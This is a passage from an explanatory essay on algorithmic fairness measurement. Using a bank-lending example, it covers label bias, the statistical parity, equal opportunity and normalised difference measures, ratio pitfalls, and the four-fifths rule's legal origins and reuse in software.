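| Creditworthy and recorded as such | 120 | 96 |
| Creditworthy but recorded as not | 80 | 8 |
| Not creditworthy | 200 | 20 |

The classifier's actual true positive rate in group B is (96 + 8) ÷ 200 = 52%, compared with 80% in group A. But an auditor who uses the recorded labels will calculate 96 ÷ 120 = 80% for group B and conclude that the bank satisfies equal opportunity. The false positive rates calculated from those labels also match, so the bank appears to satisfy equalized odds too.

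In this version of the example, both groups have a true base rate of 50%, so none of the 14-point prediction gap reflects a difference in creditworthiness. All of it comes from the difference in true positive rates (0.5 × 28 points = 14 points). The prediction gap, which doesn't depend on labels, reveals a problem that the more refined measures missed.

The 10% rate is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The classifier accepted 28 people in group B whom the records list as not creditworthy. Anywhere from none to all 28 could be mislabelled, so the true positive rate is between 48% and 62%, well below 80%.

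*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar, well-known case from American health care, in which an algorithm used the cost of patients' care as the label for how much care they needed. Hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so black patients were on average sicker than white patients to whom the algorithm assigned the same risk. Even if the costs were recorded perfectly, they were the wrong thing to predict.

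### Rival assumptions about the labels

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, separate the recorded label from the "construct", the fact that matters for the decision. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the records only contain arrests. A university wants to know whether an applicant will be a successful student, but it records whether students graduated within six years. Usually nobody can measure the construct, so anyone who chooses a fairness measure has to assume something about how the construct relates to the label.

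They compare two assumptions from earlier work. Under "We're All Equal", the construct is distributed identically in every group, so any gap in the labels is an error. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the labels are accurate. (Favier and colleagues use "We're All Equal" for something else, namely that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same chances whatever their group.)

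Yeom and Tschantz use two requirements to match measures with assumptions. Satisfying a measure should guarantee that the prediction gap is no larger than the gap in the construct, and a classifier that predicts the construct perfectly should always satisfy the measure. They prove that statistical parity meets both requirements if the groups are equal, and that equalized odds meets both if the labels are accurate. Predictive parity fails under either assumption. A classifier can accept nearly everyone in group A and almost nobody in group B and still have equal predictive values, if the few people it rejects in A and accepts in B are ones who make those values match.

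Reality is probably somewhere between the two assumptions, so they add a third, in which a fraction α of the data gap is real. The matching test is:

prediction gap ≤ α × data gap

| Assumption about the labels | Measure it supports | The bank's result |
|---|---|---|
| The groups are really equal | Statistical parity | Fails, with a gap of 14 points |
| The labels are accurate | Equalized odds | Passes |
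| A fraction α of the data gap is real | Prediction gap at most α × 20 points | Passes if α is at least 0.7 |

Under the test in the last row, the bank's 14-point gap is defensible if at least 70% of the recorded difference in creditworthiness is real. In the example with 80 mislabelled people, none of the recorded difference is real.

If the bank wrongly assumes that the labels are accurate, it continues to refuse creditworthy people in group B. If it assumes that the groups are equal when the 20-point gap is real, enforcing statistical parity limits its average accuracy across the two groups to 90% (1 − 0.20 ÷ 2), by another of Yeom and Tschantz's theorems.

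On this analysis, people who share the same aims can still disagree about the right measure because they disagree about the facts. The analysis considers only the size of gaps, though. Yeom and Tschantz mention a classifier that is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. If half of each group has the favourable outcome, that classifier has no prediction gap.

### Learning from biased labels

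A fairness constraint, which requires the classifier to satisfy some fairness measure during training, can sometimes compensate for errors in the labels. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove this in *Recovering from Biased Data*. They assume that the groups have equal true base rates, that the best possible classifier is equally accurate for both, and that the labelling errors occur at random among creditworthy members of group B.

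The bank's example changes if the 80 mislabelled people are a random selection of the creditworthy applicants. Suppose a classifier accepts 80% of truly creditworthy applicants and 10% of the others in both groups. It then accepts 80% of the mislabelled people too, or 64. On the recorded labels, its true positive rate in group B is still 96 ÷ 120 = 80%, but its false positive rate appears to be (64 + 20) ÷ 280 = 30%, compared with 10% in group A. On these biased records, the classifier satisfies equal opportunity but fails equalized odds, although it satisfies both when judged by applicants' true creditworthiness.

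Without any constraint, a learning algorithm may do much worse. Suppose 80% of group B applicants with strong files are creditworthy, but 40% of the creditworthy ones are randomly mislabelled. Only 48% of the applicants with strong files then have the favourable label, so refusing them all gives the highest accuracy on the recorded labels. Equal opportunity discourages this, because a classifier that refuses creditworthy people in group B must refuse the same share of creditworthy people in group A, where the labels are correct and each of these refusals lowers its measured accuracy.

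Blum and Stangl show that the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased records is also the best classifier for the true labels, as long as group B is not too large and the best classifier does not make too many errors. This holds for any rate of mislabelling below 100% if group B is at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than 25% of the time.

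They say that statistical parity cannot do the same, but their counterexample involves a different bias, in which positive cases from group B are missing from the data. When the only problem is random mislabelling, the best classifier is assumed to select the same share of both groups, so it also satisfies statistical parity.

All this depends on the labelling errors being random. In the earlier version of the example, the classifier accepted 80% of the correctly labelled people and 10% of the mislabelled ones, so its inputs must have differed between the two. Perhaps loan officers marked down applicants from one neighbourhood, and the classifier learned to do the same. In that case the classifier satisfies equal opportunity when measured on the records, but rejects almost half of group B's creditworthy applicants.

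The records can sometimes rule out random errors. Favier and colleagues show that random mislabelling makes the recorded chance of a favourable label a linear function of the true chance. If the errors affect 40% of creditworthy people in group B and nobody else, the recorded chance can never exceed 60%, however strong the application. A bank that finds a sizeable set of applicants in group B, 85% of whom are recorded as creditworthy, can rule out errors on that scale. Finding no such set doesn't prove that the errors occurred, because the best applicants in group B may simply be weaker.

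Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested fairness constraints by simulation so that they could compare predictions with unbiased labels. When the groups were truly equal, classifiers trained towards statistical parity were both fairer and more accurate on those labels than an ordinary classifier. They then repeated the test on COMPAS data in which the groups reoffended at different rates, treating the recorded rates as the truth. Enforcing parity reduced accuracy when there was little label bias, but helped again when there was enough. This is roughly what one would expect under Yeom and Tschantz's intermediate assumption, because parity is closer to the truth when more of the gap comes from error.

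In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured the damage wrong labels do without any constraint. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable in the training data, then tested the models on unaltered labels. The table gives the gap in true positive rates for some of their datasets.

| Dataset and attribute | No labels changed | 20% changed | All changed |
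|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult census, marital status | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| US employment survey, ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

A plausible reason the first three rows differ from the last two is that the other inputs identify a person's group almost perfectly in the first three but poorly in the last two. When a model can tell the groups apart, it can learn to treat one worse. Otherwise, it has to spread the effect of the bad labels over everyone, and on the employment survey the advantaged group's true positive rate fell too. When Ceccon and colleagues removed inputs that revealed the group, the damage shrank.

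This qualifies the usual advice to collect more data on a disadvantaged group. With 20% of the favourable labels changed, six of the eight models had a smaller gap when the training data excluded the group. Most of those differences were within the variation between runs, so they hardly justify excluding the group, but they are some reason to check the labels before adding more labelled data.

Enforcing parity on noisy labels can also make a classifier less accurate for groups whose labels were fine, as several earlier experiments found, according to *GFLC* (2025). *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) gives a theoretical example with equalized odds. It compares two sources of information with the same total noise, one of which concentrates the noise on a single group. Without constraints, a decision-maker does equally well on average with either source. Under equalized odds, a decision-maker using the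 source with concentrated noise can do no better than ignore the data, because the constraint forbids it from being more accurate for the group it has better information about.

### Evidence from outside the records

Ceccon and colleagues also propose a way to detect label bias from a dataset alone. They train a classifier and check whether it separates favourable from unfavourable cases less well in the disadvantaged group, since wrong labels would have that effect. But less informative credit files would too, so a poor result indicates a problem with the data without identifying it. To find out whether the labels are wrong, the bank needs information that was not used to produce them.

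Later outcomes are the most obvious source of evidence about whether the labels are right. The classifier accepted 30 people in group A and 28 in group B who were labelled "not creditworthy". If the labels are right, hardly any of these people should repay in either group. In the example with 80 mislabelled people, 8 of the 28 in group B would repay and none of the 30 in group A, which would be strong evidence against the labels.

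This test is weak because the bank learns nothing about people it refused, which *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) discusses as the selective labels problem. A common correction gives more weight to accepted people who had a low chance of acceptance, so that someone with a 10% chance counts ten times. The estimates become unstable when those chances are small, and the correction can't help with people who had no chance. The bank could instead lend to a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. It would lose money on some of them, but it would have direct data on the kind of applicants it refuses.

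Recorded outcomes can be biased as well. Wick and colleagues point out that the COMPAS records of reoffending cover only two years and rest on the assumption that every crime is caught. Repayment records are better than arrest records because the bank sees every missed payment. But if members of group B pay higher interest for the same loan, they will default more often as a result.

Relabelling doesn't require waiting. The bank could remove names, addresses and other signs of group membership from a random sample of old files and have experienced loan officers judge them again. In the example, 80 of the 280 people in group B with unfavourable labels are creditworthy, so a random sample of 100 of their files should contain about 29 creditworthy people, while a similar sample from group A should contain none. This works if the files contain the relevant facts and the original officers misjudged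 them. If the files themselves are biased, for instance because they leave out rent payments, the new labels will repeat the old errors. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that label bias mainly affects fields where true labels are impossible or expensive to obtain, and these are the fields where relabelling is hardest.

Automatically corrected labels can't show that the groups are equal if the correction method was designed to bring them closer together. *GFLC*, for example, corrects noisy labels with the aim of a better balance between accuracy and statistical parity. Its corrections may still produce a better classifier.

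Paired tests examine the decision-makers. An investigator sends loan officers two applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compares the decisions over many pairs. A consistent difference shows that the officers treat the groups differently, and if those officers also produced the labels, it is good evidence that the labels are biased. Like the twin test for classifiers, the method can't detect a neutral rule that disadvantages one group, because both applications in a pair pass or fail it together.

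The legal standing of such tests is uncertain in the EU. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* quotes the EU's rights agency and the Council of Europe as saying that the Court of Justice seemed to take a different approach to this kind of testing in a 2016 case. The case concerned a lawyer who had applied for a job only in order to bring a complaint. A bank that tests its own loan officers doesn't face that difficulty, and it is also best placed to correct the labels afterwards.

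## Can the same measure be compared across datasets?

The bank may want to compare its 14-point gap with another lender's, or with its own from last year. Even with accurate labels and agreement on which explanations count, that comparison can mislead if the overall acceptance rates are very different. When nearly everyone gets a loan, or hardly anyone does, two groups' selection rates can't be far apart.

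### One ranking, many gaps

Suppose the bank accepts everyone who scores above a threshold. In its actual decisions, group A's odds of acceptance are 1.82 times group B's. If that ratio is the same at every threshold, each row of the table describes the same ranking of the same applicants with a different threshold.

| A accepted | B accepted | Prediction gap (points) | Impact ratio | B's refusal rate ÷ A's | Normalised difference |
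|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.2% | 0.8 | 0.99 | 1.81 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 83.2% | 6.8 | 0.92 | 1.68 | 0.21 |
| 45% | 31% | 14 | 0.69 | 1.25 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 5.8% | 4.2 | 0.58 | 1.05 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 0.55% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

If the bank accepted everyone or no one, the prediction gap would be zero. Žliobaitė found the same pattern in the Adult census data in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (2015). A logistic regression predicted income without sex as an input, and the gap between men and women shrank as the threshold approached either extreme. Only the threshold had changed, so the smaller gap didn't mean the classifier was fairer.

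### The largest possible gap

To make the gap comparable across datasets, Žliobaitė divides it by the largest gap possible at the same overall selection rate. The gap is largest when every member of group A is selected before any member of group B. Žliobaitė compares this to a "supposedly fictional" evacuation of the Titanic in which all first-class passengers have priority over third-class ones.

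Let π be the overall selection rate and α group A's share of the applicants. There are two cases:

- If π is at most α, everyone accepted comes from group A. A's selection rate is π/α and B's is zero, so the gap is π/α.
- If π is greater than α, the bank accepts all of group A, and everyone it refuses comes from group B. B's refusal rate is (1 − π)/(1 − α) and A's is zero, so the gap is (1 − π)/(1 − α).

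The smaller of the two expressions is always the one that applies, which gives:

maximum gap = min(π/α, (1 − π)/(1 − α))

normalised difference = prediction gap ÷ maximum gap

The bank makes 394 loans and has 600 applicants in group A. If all the loans went to group A, its selection rate would be 65.7% and B's would be zero, so the maximum gap is 0.657. The classifier's normalised difference is therefore 0.14 ÷ 0.657, or about 0.21. In the labels, 420 applicants are creditworthy, so the maximum gap is 420 ÷ 600 = 0.70, and the normalised difference is 0.20 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.29. The classifier's gap is smaller than the gap in the labels, with or without normalisation.

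The two measures give conflicting results on the Adult data. The table shows some of Žliobaitė's results, all multiplied by 100. "Massaging" means changing the training labels of some men from high to low income, and of the same number of women from low to high, until the data gap is zero.

| | Selection rate | Raw gap | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 24.7 | 19.9 | 54.4 |
| Logistic regression without sex | 20.1 | 17.6 | 59.6 |
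| Decision tree without sex | 19.6 | 17.9 | 61.8 |
| Naive Bayes without sex | 14.4 | 10.9 | 51.3 |
| Logistic regression, massaged labels | 22.1 | 6.9 | 21.3 |
| Naive Bayes, massaged labels | 15.4 | 6.8 | 29.7 |

Logistic regression narrowed the raw gap by 2.3 points but predicted a high income for fewer people. That cut the maximum possible gap from about 37 points to about 30, so the normalised difference rose. The last two rows have almost the same raw gap, but the naive Bayes gap is a much larger share of the maximum at its selection rate.

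Žliobaitė concludes that a classifier trained on discriminatory data without safeguards amplifies the discrimination. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the normalised difference can also change with the threshold. In the loan table, it rises from 0.21 to 0.33 as the bank becomes stricter, although the ranking of applicants stays the same. In the Adult labels, the odds ratio between men and women is about 3.6. If a classifier kept that odds ratio but selected 20.1% of people, its normalised difference would be about 56, so roughly two of the five points of apparent amplification could come from the lower selection rate alone.

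### A test on artificial data

In the survey of measures from the same year, Žliobaitė compared several on artificial data with a known amount of discrimination. Each run created 10,000 people with random scores and random group membership. For 50% discrimination, the program picked half of them at random and reassigned their groups so that the advantaged group had the highest scores in that half. It then gave the favourable outcome to a fixed share of all 10,000 people, starting with the highest scores. Žliobaitė averaged the results of 100 runs for each combination of discrimination, group sizes and selection rate.

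The raw gap did worst when 90% of people had the favourable outcome and 90% belonged to the protected group. With total discrimination, all 1,000 people in the advantaged group are accepted, along with 8,000 of the 9,000 in the protected group. Everyone refused is in the protected group, but its selection rate is still 89%, so the gap is only 11 points. The impact ratio is 0.89, which would pass the 80% rule. The normalised difference is 1, its maximum.

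Ratios, by contrast, overstated discrimination when favourable outcomes were rare. If 10% of people have the favourable outcome, 90% are in the protected group and discrimination is only 10%, the selection rates are 9% for the protected group and 19% for everyone else, which gives an impact ratio of 0.47. Žliobaitė recommends the normalised difference in general, and considers the raw gap good enough when groups and outcomes are both close to balanced.

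The normalised difference was bound to do best in this test because the data were generated from the same idea of a sorted queue that the measure is based on. If a share d of people are sorted by group and the rest are mixed at random, the raw gap is d times the maximum gap, so dividing by the maximum recovers d. The odds ratio, which is 1.82 in every row of the loan table, would have done best if the program had lowered the odds of everyone in the protected group by the same factor. Which measure stays constant depends on the form discrimination takes, which an auditor seldom knows in advance.

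### What normalising leaves in, and what it adds

The normalised difference also depends on how many people each group contains. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* gives an identity that shows why:

overall selection rate = B's selection rate + α × prediction gap

For the bank, the overall rate is 0.31 + 0.6 × 0.14 = 0.394. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) proves that changing the mix of groups leaves the overall rate unchanged only if the gap is zero. The raw gap is how much the overall rate would rise if the applicants went from all B to all A.

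Suppose the bank opens branches in two other towns and still accepts 45% of group A and 31% of group B in both. The normalised difference is 0.29 in the town where group A makes up 90% of applicants and 0.14 in the town where it makes up 36%. The raw gap is the better measure for this comparison, because each group's chance of a loan is the same in both towns and the raw gap is 14 points in both.

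Normalising also does not remove the effect of unequal base rates. In the earlier example of a classifier with fixed error rates, the raw gap grew from 0 to 28 points as group B's base rate fell from 50% to 10%. The normalised difference grows from 0 to 0.50 over the same range. Bargh and colleagues class a disparity as a form of deployment bias when it comes purely from the base rates of the people a model is used on. Comparing two datasets by either measure therefore mixes the effect of the classifier's behaviour with the effect of the groups' base rates.

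### Ratios and the choice of outcome

When nearly everyone gets the same answer, counting refusals instead of acceptances can change the ratio a lot. Suppose a lender accepts 98% of group A and 96% of group B. The ratio of B's acceptance rate to A's is 0.98, which looks close to equality. But the lender refuses 2% of group A and 4% of group B, so the ratio of A's refusal rate to B's is 0.5.

A common convention is to divide each group's rate by the other's and report the smaller result. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) calls this the "p-rule". The convention determines which group's rate to divide by but not which outcome to count, so this lender would still score 0.98 or 0.5, depending on the outcome.

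The choice of which outcome to measure matters most when comparing results from different fields. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluates classifiers in eight domains. In its law school data, the predicted outcome is passing the bar exam, so a ratio below 1 is bad for minority applicants. In its two lending datasets, the predicted outcome is default, so a ratio above 1 is bad for them. Inverting the lending ratios would make a value below 1 bad for minority applicants there too, but the ratios would still be based on an unfavourable outcome.

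Counting the other outcome, such as survival instead of death, can reverse a comparison. Shannin and Brumback (2022) give an example in *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions*, using the death rates of COVID-19 patients in Mexico and Italy in June 2020.

| Age | Died, Mexico | Died, Italy | Ratio of death rates (Mexico ÷ Italy) | Ratio of survival rates (Italy ÷ Mexico) | Difference (points) |
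|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 7.5% | 0.9% | 8.33 | 1.07 | 6.6 |
| 60–69 | 25.3% | 10.6% | 2.39 | 1.20 | 14.7 |

The disparity between the countries appears worse for the younger patients when measured by the ratio of death rates, but worse for the older ones when measured by the ratio of survival rates or by the difference in rates. An auditor comparing two banks could likewise reach opposite conclusions by using the ratio of refusal rates instead of the ratio of approval rates.

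Shannin and Brumback also prove that if the two ratios agree about which of two comparisons shows the larger disparity, the difference and the odds ratio agree with them. For four rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance that all these measures agree is 5/6. An auditor can therefore calculate both ratios first, and has to argue about the choice of measure only if they conflict. Agreement shows which disparity is larger, but not whether either is large.

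The contradictions follow a pattern. According to *Race and Mortality Revisited*, as survival improves, relative differences in survival tend to shrink and relative differences in mortality tend to grow. Similarly, as the bank in the loan table becomes more lenient, its impact ratio rises from 0.55 to 0.99, while its ratio of refusal rates moves away from 1, from 1.00 to 1.81. A lender that relaxes its standards without changing how it ranks people could therefore report progress using the impact ratio, while its critics could report decline using the ratio of refusal rates.

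Žliobaitė advises against ratios altogether, but *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) uses one in studying models that judge whether two photographs show the same person. It compares groups' false match rates at thresholds where the rate is 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and describes the ratio of the highest group's rate to the lowest as useful for comparisons across such thresholds. If the system wrongly matches 0.2% of pairs in one group and 0.05% in another, the difference is only 0.15 percentage points, but people in the first group face four times the risk of a false match. The ratio seems more informative for a rare, unwanted error.

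Dividing by the lowest rate also makes the measure unstable, because that rate may be close to zero. So the same paper also divides the highest rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, which a single very low rate affects less. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), which estimates fairness measures from incomplete data, similarly notes that a small shift in the underlying rates can cause a large change in the impact ratio. It excludes any scenario with a ratio above 5 because such values may indicate impossible combinations of data.

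### Averaging over all thresholds

If the problem is the choice of threshold, one could measure the gap at every threshold. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) proposes two measures that do this. One, ABCC, is the area between two curves, one per group, that show the share of the group scoring at or below each value. It equals the average size of the prediction gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and is zero only if the groups have equal selection rates at every threshold. The difference between the groups' average scores is a weaker test, because a gap in A's favour at one threshold can cancel a gap in B's favour at another.

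Researchers now report ABCC alongside the raw gap. *FairSplit* (2026) reported both for celebrity photographs, after reducing one group to 5% of the training data. Ordinary training produced a gap of 54.0 points and an ABCC of 34.2 (multiplied by 100). The debiasing method AdvDebias produced a smaller gap, 52.3, but a larger ABCC, 35.1. Both differences are within the variation between runs, so the two measures don't really contradict each other. FairSplit's own method reduced the gap to 18.2 and the ABCC to 9.7.

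ABCC can't be compared across datasets either. Halving every score halves the ABCC, even though the ranking of people stays the same. ABCC also weights thresholds that no lender would use as heavily as the one in force. It suits a developer who doesn't yet know what the threshold will be, but the bank already has one.

### Measures that run out of cases

Measures that compare people with the same label have a further problem when one label is rare. Brzezinski and colleagues studied six measures by listing every possible result for a dataset of 56 people. A table like the bank's, called a confusion matrix, has eight counts, which can add up to 56 in 553,270,671 ways. For each table, they calculated statistical parity, accuracy equality, equal opportunity, predictive equality and the two predictive parities as differences between the two groups. They then looked at how the values were distributed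 as the share of positive labels and the group sizes varied.

All six distributions changed with the share of positive labels. But statistical parity and accuracy equality kept a wide range of possible values, and their chance of being exactly zero stayed nearly constant. Both measures are undefined only if one group is empty.

Equal opportunity had few possible values when positive labels were rare. If each group has one creditworthy applicant, each true positive rate is either 0 or 1, so the difference can only be −1, 0 or 1. The difference is undefined if a group has no creditworthy applicants. Predictive equality has the same weakness when negative labels are rare. Positive and negative predictive parity were the least stable, and when the groups differed in size, their distributions were no longer symmetrical around zero.

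Brzezinski and colleagues then trained six types of classifier on subsets of the Adult data, each with 1,100 people. They varied the share of high earners from 1% to 99% while keeping equal numbers of men and women, and separately varied the share of women while keeping equal numbers of high and low earners. They repeated each evaluation 50 times, holding out a third of the data for testing. Statistical parity and accuracy equality were again the steadiest measures as the share of high earners changed. Equal opportunity became erratic when high earners were rare, and predictive equality became erratic when low earners were rare. The predictive parities were more erratic than either. Changing the share of women made little difference.

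Part of this is sampling error. If 1% of people are high earners, a test set of about 363 people contains only three or four high earners, so a single person can change a true positive rate by half or more.

### Is every confusion matrix equally likely?

The count of 553 million matrices weights each one equally. A classifier that finds none of a group's creditworthy applicants is therefore as likely as one that finds them all, and the average classifier accepts half of all applicants, whether 4% or 96% of them are creditworthy. Brzezinski and colleagues call equal weighting a strong assumption but defend it as the most inclusive view of what may happen. They also concede that such a small dataset may exaggerate how often a measure is zero or undefined.

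The finding about equal opportunity also holds under a more realistic assumption. With one creditworthy applicant in each group, the measure is zero in half of the matrices. If the classifier instead has an 80% chance of accepting each of the two applicants, the measure is zero 68% of the time. If the chances are 80% for A's applicant and 50% for B's, the measure is zero half the time, even though the real difference is 0.3. The measure can still only be −1, 0 or 1, and none of these is close to 0.3.

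The finding about statistical parity is less secure. Real classifiers seldom accept half of everyone when 1% have the favourable label. With 1% high earners in the Adult experiment, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) correctly identified 3% of the high earners and logistic regression identified 4%. With 99% high earners, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar people, evidently predicted a high income for everyone in all 50 runs. The prediction gap is then zero for the same reason as at the extremes of the loan table. A steady value near zero is poor evidence that the measure is reliable if the classifier gives nearly everyone the same prediction.

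Brzezinski and colleagues recommend statistical parity for imbalanced data, while Žliobaitė warns against using the raw gap there, although the two are the same quantity. They disagree because Brzezinski and colleagues check whether a measure still has many possible values and a constant chance of being zero, whereas Žliobaitė checks whether the same amount of discrimination still produces the same number. The bank needs the second property to compare datasets, and the matrices don't show whether a measure has it.

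The Adult subsets also had the same base rate for men and women, so the data gap was always zero. This isolates the effect of rare labels but leaves out the bank's situation. Imbalance can also change the classifier as well as the measure. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) analyses how unequal base rates and the underrepresentation of one group cause a gap in true positive rates. In its analysis, either can make the classifier stricter. If many of group B's positive cases lie near the boundary between acceptance and refusal, group B then loses more true positives than group A. So when equal opportunity worsens from one dataset to another, creditworthy people in group B may really have a lower chance of a loan.

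### Does normalising hide how many people are affected?

In the loan table, the normalised difference is higher when the bank accepts 1% of group A than when it accepts 45%, the actual rate. But giving group B the same selection rate as group A would mean about two more loans among group B's 400 applicants in the first case, and 56 more in the second. Ranking the two cases by normalised difference would therefore put the one that affects fewer people first.

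Ratios are open to the same complaint. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The impact ratios are 0.75 and 0.81, so the first employer looks worse. Yet raising the Black hiring rate to the white rate would add 5 hires per 1,000 Black applicants at the first employer and 170 at the second. They find it far from obvious that the more selective employer is the greater threat to equal opportunity. The normalised difference does better here. If the groups are of equal size, it is 0.14 for the first employer and 0.46 for the second.

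The reply to the objection is that few people may be affected only because there is little to hand out. Suppose an employer has ten posts and the bank's 1,000 applicants apply for them. If all ten go to group A, the raw gap is only 1.7 points, while the normalised difference is 1. Compared with a proportional split, group B has lost about four jobs, or 40% of the posts. An auditor who saw only the raw gap would probably dismiss it as negligible.

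The reply justifies calculating the normalised difference, but not using it alone. The measure is most useful for comparing classifiers on the same applicants, where the mix of groups is fixed and only the selection rate varies. To judge how much harm a gap does, the bank should multiply the raw gap by the number of people in the disadvantaged group. Anyone can calculate both figures, and all the ratios, from the two groups' sizes and selection rates, so a lender that publishes those four numbers lets readers choose their own measure. Many research papers omit the equivalent figures. Shannin and Brumback cite a review of 222 papers, 35% of which didn't report the underlying risks anywhere.

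## What does a fixed tolerance allow?

Once the bank has chosen a measure, it needs a tolerance, the largest disparity it will accept. Its gap of 14 points, or 0.14, fails a tolerance of 0.05 or 0.10 and passes one of 0.15. Software developers and researchers often use 0.8 for a ratio of selection rates and 0.05 for a difference between them. The 0.8 comes from American employment law, where it had a much narrower purpose.

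### The four-fifths rule

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let American employers use professionally developed ability tests, provided that they did not design, intend or use them to discriminate. Some employers concluded that they could use any professional test as long as they did not intend to discriminate. In 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment part of the Act (Title VII), issued guidelines that rejected this reading. If a test screened out a higher proportion of minority applicants, the employer had to show that it measured or predicted job performance. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. By the end of 1976, however, federal agencies were using two sets of guidelines. Four agencies agreed on a single set in 1978 and explained it in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection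 Procedures* (1978).

Under these Uniform Guidelines, agencies compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of "adverse impact". The agencies called this a rule of thumb for drawing their attention to serious discrepancies, not a legal definition of discrimination. They also warned against applying it automatically. An employer that recruits widely among minorities may attract unusually many minority applicants and so select a smaller share of them. An employer with a bad reputation may discourage minorities from applying, which makes its ratio look better than it should.

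*Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), a set of official answers to common questions, gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The last three rates are 85%, 80% and 75% of the highest rate, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians. The employer then has to change its hiring procedure or justify it, usually by showing that it predicts job performance.

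The EEOC's regulations (2024) still list exceptions to the rule. A disparity within the rule's tolerance can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger disparity may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting made the pool of applicants atypical.

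The rule's purpose doesn't explain the choice of four-fifths. A limit of three-quarters or nine-tenths would also have directed attention to large discrepancies.

### From hiring to software

The best-known version of the rule in computing comes from Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They define a dataset as having disparate impact if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes is at most 0.8 times the majority's. They acknowledge that disparate impact is not itself illegal and that their definition ignores statistical significance.

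*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) describes how the formula differs from the agencies' regulation. The formula defines disparate impact, whereas the agencies' rule produced evidence of adverse impact. The formula also applies to any yes-or-no decision and any two groups, not just to employment decisions and groups defined by race, sex or ethnicity. It compares the minority with the majority instead of comparing each group with whichever group had the highest rate.

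The change of comparison group matters when a minority does better than the majority. If an employer selects 45% of the majority and 60% of a minority, the formula gives 1.33, which passes. Under the 1978 regulation, the minority is the reference group, so the majority's ratio is 0.75, which fails. The one-sidedness that Hardt and colleagues noticed in the 80% rule is therefore in the formula, not the regulation. A ratio of exactly 0.8 also fails under the formula, though it passes under the regulation.

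Watkins and colleagues also looked at seven software tools for checking fairness, and found that six suggested a threshold of 80%. One of them, Audit-AI, described it as a legal requirement. IBM's AI Fairness 360 used an equivalent limit in a tutorial on medical spending, which has nothing to do with hiring. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but they found a data scientist who had looked for one there and then taken the 80% from IBM's tool.

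The value of 0.05 has no comparable history. Liu and colleagues, for example, used it to separate strata with larger gaps from those with smaller gaps. People may favor 0.05 partly because significance tests often use a 5% level, but that level limits how often a test raises a false alarm and has no bearing on how large a gap is acceptable.

### What epsilon limits

Papers usually write the tolerance as ε, but they use it for different quantities. Le Quy and colleagues credit the best-known use to a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues. Under that definition, a classifier satisfies statistical parity if the selection rates of any two groups differ by at most ε, a value the user chooses.

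Developers also use ε, then called the slack, during training. They set the algorithm to find the most accurate classifier whose prediction gap is at most ε. If the most accurate classifier without this limit has a larger gap, the algorithm will typically narrow the gap only to ε, because narrowing it further would reduce accuracy. A slack of 0.05 therefore tends to produce a gap of about 0.05 on the training data, even if the developer intended the slack only as a margin for error.

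In *fairmodels*, a package for the programming language R (Wiśniewski and Biecek, 2021), ε limits a ratio. A model passes if the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the advantaged group's lies between ε and 1/ε. The default ε of 0.8 allows ratios from 0.8 to 1.25. Someone who set ε to 0.05, thinking it limited a difference, would allow ratios from 0.05 to 20, and almost every model would pass.

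Feldman and colleagues use ε for an error rate. To test a dataset before anyone builds a classifier from it, they ask how well the other attributes predict a person's group. If those attributes can't predict the group, no classifier that relies on them can treat the groups very differently. They measure how poorly the attributes predict the group with the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups. Guessing the group by coin toss gives a balanced error rate of 50%.

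| Use of ε | What it limits | Typical value | Stricter when ε is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Difference between selection rates | Left to the user | Smaller |
| Constrained training | Prediction gap during training | Left to the developer | Smaller |
| *fairmodels* | Ratio of two groups' rates | 0.8 | Larger |
| Feldman and colleagues | Error rate in guessing a person's group | Depends on the selection rate | Larger |

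### Converting a ratio into a difference

A tolerance of 0.05 for the difference in selection rates permits rates of 55% for group A and 50% for group B, a ratio of 0.91. It also permits rates of 6% and 1%, a ratio of 0.17, where an applicant from group A is six times as likely to be selected as one from group B.

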